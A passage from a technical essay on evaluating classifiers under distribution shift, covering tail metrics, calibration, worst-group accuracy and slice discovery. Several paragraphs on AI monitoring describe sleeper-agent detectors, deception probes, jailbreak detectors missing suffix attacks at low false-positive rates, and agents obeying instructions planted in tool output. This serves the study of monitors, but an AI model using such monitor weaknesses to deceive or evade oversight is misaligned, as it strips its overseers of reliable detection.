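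Wrong labels can cause much the same collapse as OOD data, so a collapse doesn't prove that the test set contains OOD data. If 2% of the messages labelled harmless were ordinary harmful messages that an annotator had misread, TPR at 1% FPR would fall from 83% to about 48%. The evaluator can often tell which is the cause by reading the 100 or so highest-scoring "harmless" messages, which takes an afternoon.

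### From privacy attacks to monitors for AI

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) made an influential case for tail metrics in privacy research. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has an accuracy of 50.05%. An attack that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody has the same accuracy, but only the first can expose anyone.

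The team found a real example in a simple attack that guesses an image was in the training data if the model has a low loss on it (that is, gives the correct label a high probability). On an image classifier, the attack had an accuracy of 60%, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR was zero. It was right about only 48% of the 1% of images it was most confident were in the training data, but about all of the 1% it was most confident were not. The overall accuracy didn't show that the attack's most confident guesses were reliable only for images it judged to be outside the training data.

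Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and drawing the ROC curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary plot, all FPRs below 1% occupy the first hundredth of the width, whereas a logarithmic axis makes the step from 0.1% to 1% as wide as the step from 10% to 100%. The message filter's hidden group would appear on an ordinary plot as a narrow gap at the left edge, which is easy to overlook. A log-log plot would make it easier to see that the curve has no points below an FPR of 2%.

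The online post *PSA* argues that AI alignment research should adopt the same practice. It responds to an Anthropic blog post about detecting "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Most of the detectors in the Anthropic post had AUCs of about 0.99, which leaves little room to show that a new detector is better. *PSA* recommends reporting TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, along with log-log ROC plots, because rare failures matter a lot in alignment.

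In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) chose a threshold with a 1% false positive rate on chat data unrelated to deception. Their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at that threshold, but they still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. The 1% rate applies to ordinary chat, and the probe might flag honest answers more often in situations where a model has a reason to deceive.

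Other detectors perform much worse at a low FPR than we would expect from their AUC. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a family of jailbreaks called SAA, which add a suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for this family. If the scores of the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, that AUC would correspond to a TPR of about 63% at 5% FPR. The actual TPR was 0.2%, because nearly all SAA prompts scored a little below the threshold. At 1% FPR, none of the activation-based detectors caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average across the twelve families, although their average AUCs were as high as 0.962.

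Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found something similar with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The monitors predicted whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUC of 0.922, but at a threshold chosen for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two other monitors had thresholds chosen for a 10% false alarm rate, but their actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. The sample is small, and Gao doesn't conclude that such monitors always fail. In two other settings, such monitors detected more at low false alarm rates than the simpler classifiers they were compared with.

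Results at the extremes of the scores sometimes agree with the AUC. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem was correct. When a standard probe moved from one set of problems to another, its TPR at 10% FPR fell from 40.7% to 18.3%. Across methods, the TPRs followed the same pattern as the AUCs. However, a 10% FPR is high enough that a small hidden group could fall entirely within the false positives.

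Evaluators who want a single number can average the TPR over the low-FPR end of the ROC curve. Lightning AI's *Log AUC* measures the area under this curve with the FPR on a logarithmic scale. Averaged this way over FPRs between 0.1% and 10%, the message filter's TPR falls from 0.81 to 0.30 when the hidden group is present.

Gao trained a monitor to maximise the ordinary area under the ROC curve below 10% FPR. The full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for 10% FPR, the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual FPR fell. Anyone choosing by full AUC would have rejected the monitor that worked better at that threshold. However, training for 5% FPR lowered the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%, so the method is not reliable.

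### Precision when positives are rare

TPR and FPR stay the same under label shift, but the people who handle a filter's alarms mostly notice its precision, which also depends on p, the proportion of harmful messages:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

At the strict threshold, the filter has a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 1%. Its precision is 99% on the test set, where half of the messages are harmful. If only 1% are harmful in real use, its precision falls to 46% at the same TPR and FPR, because among 10,000 messages it catches 83 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

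Label shift also worsens the effect of a hidden group. Throughout the table, the threshold is 2.33 and the group makes up 2% of harmless messages.

| Share of messages that are harmful | Precision without the hidden group | Precision with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 97% |
| 10% | 90% | 76% |
| 1% | 46% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 3% |

The group lowers the filter's precision by only about two points on a balanced test set, but halves it when 1% of messages are harmful. An evaluator who knows roughly how common harmful messages will be can calculate the drop in advance from the TPR and FPR.

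The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision over all thresholds, with recall being another name for TPR. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves two formulas that show how it differs from the AUC:

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(y = 0) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)],

where E is the average over thresholds t placed at the scores of the positives. Dividing by the share of examples above the threshold gives extra weight to false alarms among the highest scores, which is where the hidden group is. The group lowers the filter's AUPRC from 0.99 to about 0.91, compared with a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 in the AUC. But the formula for AUPRC also includes P(y = 0), the proportion of negatives, so AUPRC can fall just because positives have become rarer.

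The AUC does not have this problem. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the AUC can be interpreted as accuracy averaged across label shift, although it does not measure calibration, which is whether the scores are accurate as probabilities.

This stability can prevent a false conclusion. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) compares two classifiers on diabetes data in which the disease was more common in the OOD population than in the training population. With the threshold at 0.5, the new classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, was 0.089 higher than the baseline's. This advantage disappeared when the baseline's threshold was also chosen on the training population. The new classifier's AUC was no better than the baseline's.

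An operator who knows the new class proportions can choose a new threshold to restore precision, but the system then handles fewer cases. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied rules for deciding which customer requests a system should answer automatically. Precision fell to 75.3% when the share of requests outside the system's scope rose from 6.25%, the share in the original evaluation data, to 30%. Reweighting the data to match the new proportions brought precision back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

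### How much data a tail metric needs

At 1% FPR, the threshold depends on the 50 highest-scoring of the 5,000 harmless messages. Another sample of the same size would have 50 above that threshold, give or take seven. With sampling error among the harmful messages included, the measured TPR has a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 0.2 for accuracy. At 0.1% FPR, the threshold depends on only five messages, and the standard error of the TPR grows to about five points, which is too large to reliably distinguish two filters whose TPRs differ by a few points.

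With real scores, the TPR can depend even more sharply on the chosen FPR than it does with bell curves. For the SAA jailbreaks on Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK's TPR jumped from 11% to 100% as the FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%. They measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts, so this increase corresponds to only 11 more false positives.

A hidden group that exceeds the budget is much easier to detect, because the drop in TPR is large. In a sample of only 300 harmless messages, the 1% budget is three messages, and about six messages would come from the hidden group. The chance of drawing at least four, enough to push the TPR to zero, is about 85%. Detecting the same group through accuracy took about 9,000 labelled messages a month.

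Setting a threshold that will hold in future has its own minimum. Suppose a developer places it at the highest score among m independent harmless examples. The true FPR is above α only if all m examples happen to fall outside the top α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)^m. To keep that risk below 5%, the developer needs

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

Gao uses this formula to show that a 5% limit requires at least 59 harmless examples, a 1% limit at least 299, and a 0.1% limit at least 2,995. One of Gao's tests, of a web-browsing agent, had only 23 independent harmless examples, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao warns against counting its FPR of zero as a success. The guarantee also requires future harmless inputs to come from the same distribution, so it does not cover a group that first appears after deployment.

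The examples used to measure the false positive rate (FPR) must also be independent, and ten messages from one conversation usually aren't. Repeated checks also multiply false alarms. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a harmless task, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the checks are independent. An operator who can interrupt only 5% of harmless tasks would need an FPR of about 0.5% per check, and a correspondingly larger sample to measure it.

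## Calibration and log loss under shift

An error rate counts every wrong answer equally, however sure the classifier was. Many classifiers also give a probability for their answer, and a wrong answer given with near certainty can reveal unfamiliar data that the error count hides. For the message filter, the two bell curves determine the probability p that a message with score s is harmful:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 3.29 × (s − 1.645).

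A message at the ordinary threshold has p = 50%, and one at the harmful mean has p = 99.6%.

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the messages it rates 80% likely to be harmful should be harmful. The filter is calibrated on its original, balanced test set, but Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that calibration is relative to one distribution. If only 1% of messages are harmful, the odds of harm are 99 times lower than on the test set, so messages that the filter rates 99% are harmful only half the time. An operator who knows the new proportion can correct the filter's odds by the same factor. This correction works for label shift, but not for messages from an unfamiliar source.

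The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, such as 80–90%, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. With two classes, one can also bin by the probability of the positive class and compare it with the share of positives. The ECE figures for the message filter use this version.

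A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. A filter that rated every message 50% would have an ECE of zero on the balanced test set, but its ratings wouldn't help the operator distinguish the two classes.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a penalty for each stated probability once the true label is known. The rule is proper if stating the true probability minimises the expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other statement has a higher expected penalty. *Calibration in Context* (2026) writes the strict condition as

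E[S(p, Y)] < E[S(q, Y)] for every q ≠ p,

where S is the penalty and the label Y follows the distribution p.

The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that a message is harmful, and y is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. Some researchers sum it over both classes, which doubles it (*RCProb*, 2026). Log loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true label.

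Suppose a message has a 70% chance of being harmful. The table shows what a classifier can expect for three different statements.

| Stated probability | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 70% | 0.246 | 0.685 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 99% | 70% | 0.294 | 1.389 |

Both scores are lowest for the honest statement, but accuracy is the same in every row. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore says that accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. More exactly, it is proper but not strictly proper, because stating honest probabilities never lowers expected accuracy, but exaggerating them may not lower it either. ECE is not proper in either sense.

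In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) explain that one can build a proper scoring rule by using the stated probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, then recording the loss that results. A better score therefore means better decisions. They conclude that evaluators should compare classifiers by proper scoring rules, and use calibration metrics only to diagnose a classifier they can still change.

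The average of any proper score splits into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the Brier score a classifier would get by always predicting the overall share of each class. Discrimination is how much the classifier's outputs would improve on that score if they were perfectly calibrated. On the original test set, the filter's Brier score of 0.037 is 0 (miscalibration) − 0.213 (discrimination) + 0.25 (uncertainty).

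### The penalty for confident mistakes

Suppose the filter gives each of the 100 hidden harmless messages a probability of harm of 1 − 10⁻⁸. This corresponds to a score of about 7.2, slightly above the highest score expected among 5,000 harmful messages. The true label gets a probability of only 10⁻⁸, so each hidden message adds −ln(10⁻⁸) = 18.4 to the total log loss. Together, the 100 messages raise the average log loss over all 10,000 messages by 0.18, from about 0.13 to 0.31.

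The Brier penalty for a single message can't exceed 1, so a group that makes up 1% of the test set can add at most 0.01 to the Brier score. Log loss has no upper limit. A harmless message rated 99% likely to be harmful has a Brier penalty of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. If the predicted probability rises to 1 − 10⁻⁸, the Brier penalty rises only to about 1, while the log loss rises to 18.4.

The table compares the hidden group with the app update that raised every score by one standard deviation. The figures leave out sampling noise.

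| Test set | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.990 | 0.037 | 0.13 | 0 |
| With 100 hidden messages | 0.970 | 0.047 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| All scores raised | 0.990 | 0.099 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Log loss more than doubles in both cases, so the increase reveals a problem but not its cause. ECE helps to tell the two cases apart. A large rise in log loss with almost no change in ECE suggests a few very confident mistakes, while a rise in both suggests that the probabilities are wrong throughout. ECE alone would be a poor way to detect the hidden group, because with 10,000 messages in ten bins, sampling noise would give even a perfectly calibrated filter a measured ECE of about 0.005.

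The 0.18 rise in log loss is easy to distinguish from noise, because with 1,000 messages a month, the log loss of two clean months would typically differ by about 0.02. Log loss also covers both ends of the score range, whereas tail metrics need a separate number for each end. A hidden group of harmful messages that the filter rated 10⁻⁸ would raise log loss by the same amount.

However, log loss rises sharply only when the filter is confident as well as wrong. If the hidden messages all score 2.0, the filter still flags every one but gives each a 76% probability of being harmful, so each has a log loss of just 1.4. The overall log loss rises from 0.13 to 0.14.

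### Averaging over a stated range of class proportions

The penalty of 18.4 is for a harmless message rated 1 − 10⁻⁸. If the operator adjusts the threshold to the share of harmful messages, the filter would flag this message even if only about one message in 100 million were harmful. When both kinds of error count equally, log loss is proportional to the error rate averaged over all possible class proportions, spaced evenly in log odds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* objects that this range is too broad to be clinically useful.

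The paper's interpretation of the AUC as accuracy averaged over label shift is similar, but it requires calibrated scores. Draw a random message from a balanced set and let t be the probability of harm that the filter gives it. Set the share of harmful messages to 1 − t, adjust the threshold to suit, and calculate the accuracy. The average of this accuracy over many draws is the AUC. (The printed theorem has an extra factor of ½, which must be a slip, since a perfect classifier has both an accuracy and an AUC of 1.)

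The classifier's own scores determine which class proportions count most, as in David Hand's average over error costs. About 85% of the message filter's probabilities are below 10% or above 90%, so its AUC mostly reflects accuracy on mixtures in which one class makes up more than 90% of the messages. Another classifier would weight the proportions differently, even on the same data. The AUC also describes an ideally calibrated version of the classifier, which may be better than the one in use.

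The proposed alternative is a log score for which the evaluator chooses lower and upper bounds, a and b, on the share of positives. The score averages performance between these bounds, again evenly in log odds, and can give false alarms and misses different costs. To compute it, the evaluator clips the probabilities, so any value beyond the relevant thresholds is set to the nearest one.

With equal costs, clipping caps the penalty for one harmless message at ln(b/a), which is 2.3 for a range from a = 1% to b = 10%. The hidden group still clearly affects the score. Averaged over that range, the filter's error rate is about 1.3% without the group and more than 3% with it.

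The researchers applied the method to predictions of death in intensive care. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the probabilities for African American patients were badly miscalibrated. The new score expresses both effects in the same unit, so an evaluator can weigh one against the other. The researchers treat the case as an illustration, because the public sample is too small to support conclusions about the full dataset.

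### Calibration as the shift increases

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested on a large scale whether probabilities remain reliable under shift. They distorted images in 16 ways at five strengths each, tested a text classifier on newsgroup topics that were not in its training data, and randomly replaced categories in data on advertisement clicks. Accuracy and the quality of the probabilities both declined as the shift increased, with every method they used.

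One of the methods was temperature scaling, a common calibration fix that divides a network's outputs by a constant, chosen on unshifted data, before converting them into probabilities. On images, it kept ECE low for small distortions but not for large ones. On shifted advertising data, it made the Brier score worse. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

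Proper scores such as the Brier score can reveal differences between methods that accuracy misses. In a test on handwritten digits, every method's accuracy fell to similar levels as the digits were rotated or moved, but their Brier scores diverged. The method with the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits had the best Brier score under strong shift, because it was less often confidently wrong.

Newer training methods have improved on some of these results. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of distortion on two image datasets. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) finds that models trained for a specific task typically become somewhat overconfident under shift, while general image-and-text models such as CLIP can be underconfident.

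The problem was still severe for satellite images in August 2026. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each, using four datasets for classifying whole images and five for labelling individual pixels. They then added simulated sensor noise and motion blur at five strengths, and clouds for the whole-image datasets.

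On clean images, the satellite encoders had an average accuracy of 84.7% and an ECE of 0.034, compared with 83.9% and 0.038 for the photograph encoders. The random baseline was only 73.9% accurate, but its ECE of 0.039 was almost as good. At the third level of cloud, mean accuracy across all 16 encoders fell to 34%. At the fifth, it was 15%, ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and nearly all the models were overconfident.

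ECE on clean images barely predicted which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. The rank correlation between encoders' ECE on clean images and at the third cloud level was 0.07, compared with 0.39 for accuracy. Temperature scaling barely changed the satellite encoders' ECE at that level (0.400 before and 0.403 after). Ensembles helped only partly. A more elaborate probabilistic classifier roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

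Letting the models abstain did not solve the problem. Declining to classify the 10% of images a model is least sure about should raise its accuracy on the rest, but this gain shrank to zero as the distortions grew stronger and became slightly negative for some of the most overconfident models. The models made many of their errors with high confidence, so abstaining did not remove those errors.

The distortions were synthetic, and retraining the encoders might change the results. The shift also affected every test image, so accuracy alone showed that the models had failed. If images with the third level of cloud instead made up 1% of an otherwise clean test set, mean accuracy would fall by only half a point, and the satellite encoders' average ECE would rise by less than 0.004.

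### False alarms and misleading repairs

Wrong labels affect log loss as well as tail metrics. If annotators had marked 100 ordinary harmful messages as harmless, the filter's log loss would rise from 0.13 to 0.18. If a more confident filter rated ordinary harmful messages at 1 − 10⁻⁸, the same labeling mistakes would raise its log loss as much as the hidden group does. Here too, the evaluator can look for the cause by reading the messages with the largest penalties first.

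If a classifier gives the true label a probability of zero, the log loss is infinite. Evaluators therefore usually set a minimum probability, and their choice affects the result. With a minimum of 10⁻⁶, each hidden message would add 13.8 instead of 18.4, and the filter's log loss would be 0.26 instead of 0.31. Two published figures are comparable only if they use the same minimum or no prediction is extreme enough for the minimum to matter.

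Log loss has no upper bound, which also prevents statistical guarantees. A kind of input that occurs once in 100,000 messages could have a large enough penalty to dominate the true average, yet be missing from most test sets. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore monitor bounded losses such as the Brier score. Their method raises an alarm once labelled data show, at a chosen confidence level, that the loss has increased by more than a set tolerance. The operator can check after every new label without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. But a hidden group that makes up 1% of the data can raise the Brier score by at most 0.01, so with a tolerance of 0.01 it would not trigger an alarm, however much data arrived.

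Recalibration can improve log loss without improving any decision. Suppose an engineer caps all the filter's probabilities of harm at 97.5%. Each hidden message now has a log loss of 3.7, and the overall log loss falls from 0.31 to about 0.17. The filter still flags all 100 hidden messages at the ordinary threshold, so the cap doesn't help the chess forum.

Recalibration can make decisions worse. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studied language models that judge another model's answers by stating the probability that each is correct. It adjusted these probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the log odds. This lowered log loss by an average of 2.56 over 448 transfers from one kind of task to another. The paper then fitted the scaling on all the other tasks together and accepted every answer with a probability of at least 50%, with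 a penalty of 0.5 for declining an answer. The expected penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Scaling had pushed many probabilities below 50%, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%.

Temperature scaling fitted on only 16 labels from the new task made the Brier score worse in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the old task. Neither method is likely to help with a hidden group of unfamiliar inputs, because each applies the same adjustment to every input.

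A filter can also be well calibrated on average while making opposite errors on different groups of messages. Suppose it gives every message in a batch an 80% chance of being harmful, and half the messages come from one forum and half from another. If 95% of the first forum's messages and 65% of the second's are harmful, the average is 80% and the ECE is zero. The log loss is 0.50, but it would be 0.42 if the filter gave the first forum's messages 95% and the second's 65%. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) calls such a difference the grouping loss. In its worked example, a Brier score of 0.38 consists of 0.005 from miscalibration, 0.025 from grouping and 0.35 from unavoidable uncertainty.

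The evaluator can't determine the grouping loss from the overall score. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes a diagram that can reveal it. The diagram splits the examples in each confidence bin into two groups by their input features, choosing the split that makes the groups' accuracies differ most. Making the diagram therefore requires the features as well as the classifier's outputs.

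### Prediction sets under shift

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible labels instead of a probability. The developer uses held-out labelled data to decide how large the sets must be to contain the true label at a target rate, such as 90%. This rate is guaranteed for new data if they are exchangeable with the held-out data, which roughly means that the order of the examples carries no information. Under distribution shift, the sets can contain the true label much less often than the target rate.

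*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested conformal prediction on eight supply-chain classification tasks, with a target coverage (the share of prediction sets containing the true label) of 90%. Lee trained the classifiers on data up to February 2020 and chose the size of the prediction sets using data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. On data from after July 2020, coverage ranged from 12% to 99.9%. Standard tests detected distribution shift on all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage.

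Coverage tended to fall most on tasks where the classifier relied heavily on one input feature. The pattern also held when Lee added eight datasets from other fields, but it was weak for random forests and neural networks. An adaptive method, which changes the size of the prediction sets as new labels arrive, restored much of the lost coverage. But on one task, its sets contained 74–89% of the 459 possible classes, too many to be useful in practice.

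Coverage, like accuracy, is an average over examples, so a small hidden group has little effect on it. If 1% of the data are unfamiliar and none of their prediction sets contain the true label, coverage falls from 90% to 89.1%.

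## Finding the subgroup that the average hides

An evaluator who knows which groups a test set contains can calculate accuracy for each one and report the lowest. This is worst-group accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(correct | g).

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to test classifiers on groups that break a pattern in the training data. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard neural network had an average accuracy of 97.3% on test images, but only 60.0% in its worst group. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Training accuracy didn't show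 this gap, because it was at least 99.9% in every group.

Two classifiers can have almost the same average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy. In another experiment with the bird photographs, Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early. A network trained in the standard way averaged 93.8% accuracy but reached 6.7% on its worst group, while one trained to minimise the loss in its worst group averaged 93.2% and reached 86.0%.

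The message filter's worst-group accuracy depends on what the test set records about each message. If it records the source, the worst group is the 100 hidden messages, with an accuracy of 0%. With only class labels, the worst group is the harmless messages, at 93.1%. A topic label might give a figure in between. For example, a "games" category containing the 100 hidden messages and 900 familiar harmless ones would have an accuracy of 85.5%.

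The data within a recorded group can also shift. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports a test in which the mix of bird species changed within a minority group while the group labels stayed the same. Worst-group accuracy dropped noticeably for most existing methods.

### Groups that nobody has recorded

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes hidden stratification, in which a dataset contains unrecognised, unlabelled subsets of cases that may affect a model's training, its performance and patient outcomes. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and a classifier might miss one kind while its overall results look good.

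Their most worrying example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing a chest X-ray classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the treatment, so it did worse on untreated patients, the ones in danger.

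Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this kind of search "error auditing". It can find groups that nobody had thought of, but the auditor may overlook a rare one. They also tried schema completion, in which experts list the important subgroups in advance and label the test data by subgroup. Using these labels, they found that a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Schema completion can't reveal a group missing from the experts' list.

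Their third approach was to automatically cluster the images of one class by the network's internal representation, then compare clusters with high and low error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. But on X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters had similar proportions of images with metal hardware (29% and 26%), even though the classifier was much more accurate on hardware than on other abnormalities.

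*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises testing on each relevant subset, such as each type of scanner, which requires metadata identifying the subsets. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that such metadata are often incomplete or missing in medical imaging, and that important failures don't always follow the recorded categories.

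### How slice discovery works

Slice-discovery methods automatically search for error slices without needing group labels. An error slice is a set of examples that share some feature and on which the classifier often fails. Most methods first turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. They then cluster the embeddings, often using the true labels and the classifier's predictions to group similar mistakes. Finally, a person or a language model looks for what the members of each high-error cluster have in common. *Domino* (2022) uses an embedding shared by images and text, which lets it describe slices in words. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on models available only through an online service.

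*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) tested how well such methods recover known slices. For each known slice, it took the discovered slice that matched best and counted how many of its ten most typical members belonged to the known one. On the bird photographs, with an ordinary network, Domino scored 53%, a method called GEORGE 34%, and plain clustering that ignores errors 5%. When all members of Domino's best matches were counted, instead of only the ten most typical, just 5% came from the known slices.

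Their own method, CB-SLICE, scored 78–83% on the same photographs, and 70–76% of the examples in its slices came from the known slices. It requires a classifier that predicts named features, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the class from them, so someone has to label the features. The comparison also somewhat favours CB-SLICE, because the method clusters only misclassified examples, which are more likely to belong to an error slice.

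CB-SLICE also found failures that the known groups didn't explain. The classifier got about 80% of landbirds on water right, so the background alone did not determine its mistakes. In one slice, it misclassified landbirds as medium-sized and then as waterbirds. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. An evaluator who recorded only the background would have missed this pattern.

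*GH-ESD* (Zhang, 2025) notes that most tests of slice discovery use whole-image classification and simplified spurious correlations, such as a classifier relying on a water background to identify waterbirds. Success on these tests may not carry over to more complex failures.

A subgroup can be hard to find in a network's embeddings because networks learn to ignore details that don't help with their task, such as how sharp an image is. Those details may still cause failures on another hospital's images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) therefore clusters X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail instead of using the network. Because AUCs differ even between random groups if the groups are small, it compares these clusters with random ones that have the same sizes and mix of labels. The AUC varied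 more between the real clusters than between the random ones, in some cases almost twice as much.

Halimi and colleagues also pooled the images with the most unusual profiles. The AUC for these images was often below average but sometimes above it. They take both results as evidence that unusual images behave differently, although a small group's AUC can be above or below average by chance.

### OODSelect: where better models do worse

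Slice discovery looks for examples on which one classifier fails. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang et al., 2025) instead looks for OOD examples on which classifiers with higher ID accuracy do worse. Across many models, higher ID accuracy usually goes with higher OOD accuracy, but this could be true on average and false for a large part of the OOD data.

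Suppose three message filters have ID accuracies of 90%, 93% and 95%, and correctly classify 60%, 65% and 70% of unfamiliar messages. The filters rank in the same order on both measures, but the order reverses on the quarter of unfamiliar messages that are about chess, where they score 60%, 40% and 20%. The average hides this reversal because the filters score 60%, 73% and 87% on the other three quarters.

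OODSelect searches for such a subset without knowing what its members have in common. The researchers train N models on the ID data, varying their architecture and settings, and measure each model's accuracy on ID test data. They then run every model on d labelled OOD examples and record Zᵢⱼ = 1 if model i is right about example j, and 0 if it is wrong. A selection s gives each example a 1 (included) or a 0 (left out). The accuracy of model i on a selection of S examples is

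aᵢ(s) = (1/S) Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ sⱼ.

For a chosen size S, the aim is to find the selection with the lowest correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples:

minimise corr(Φ⁻¹(a_ID), Φ⁻¹(a(s))) subject to Σⱼ sⱼ = S.

The correlation is computed across the N models. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, spreads out accuracies close to 0 or 1. There are too many possible selections to try one by one, so OODSelect lets each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and adds a penalty, λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)², when the sⱼ don't sum to the chosen size S. It can then improve the selection step by step with gradient descent.

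Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of the models to find the selection, 20% to choose between settings and the last 20% to measure the final correlation.

For chest X-rays, 1,800 models were trained on four datasets to detect whether an image showed any abnormality. On a fifth dataset of 71,433 images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 of these images (77%) it was −0.60. The paper's appendix instead gives −0.46 for a subset of that size. Whichever figure is right, the correlation is also negative on a subset of 50,000 images (about 70%), for which the appendix gives −0.83.

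Terra Incognita consists of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. For models trained on photographs from three locations, the correlation was 0.89 on all the photographs from a fourth, but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000, about a sixth of the total. In PACS, the models learned to recognise objects in photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the OOD data were sketches. The correlation was 0.81 on all the sketches, and OODSelect found only a small subset where it was negative.

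For each dataset, the table gives the largest tested subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, based on the appendix figures. The rank correlation in the last column uses only the order of the models, so a few models with extreme accuracies can't dominate it.

| OOD data | Correlation on all examples | Largest subset at −0.3 or lower | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
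|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
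| PACS sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

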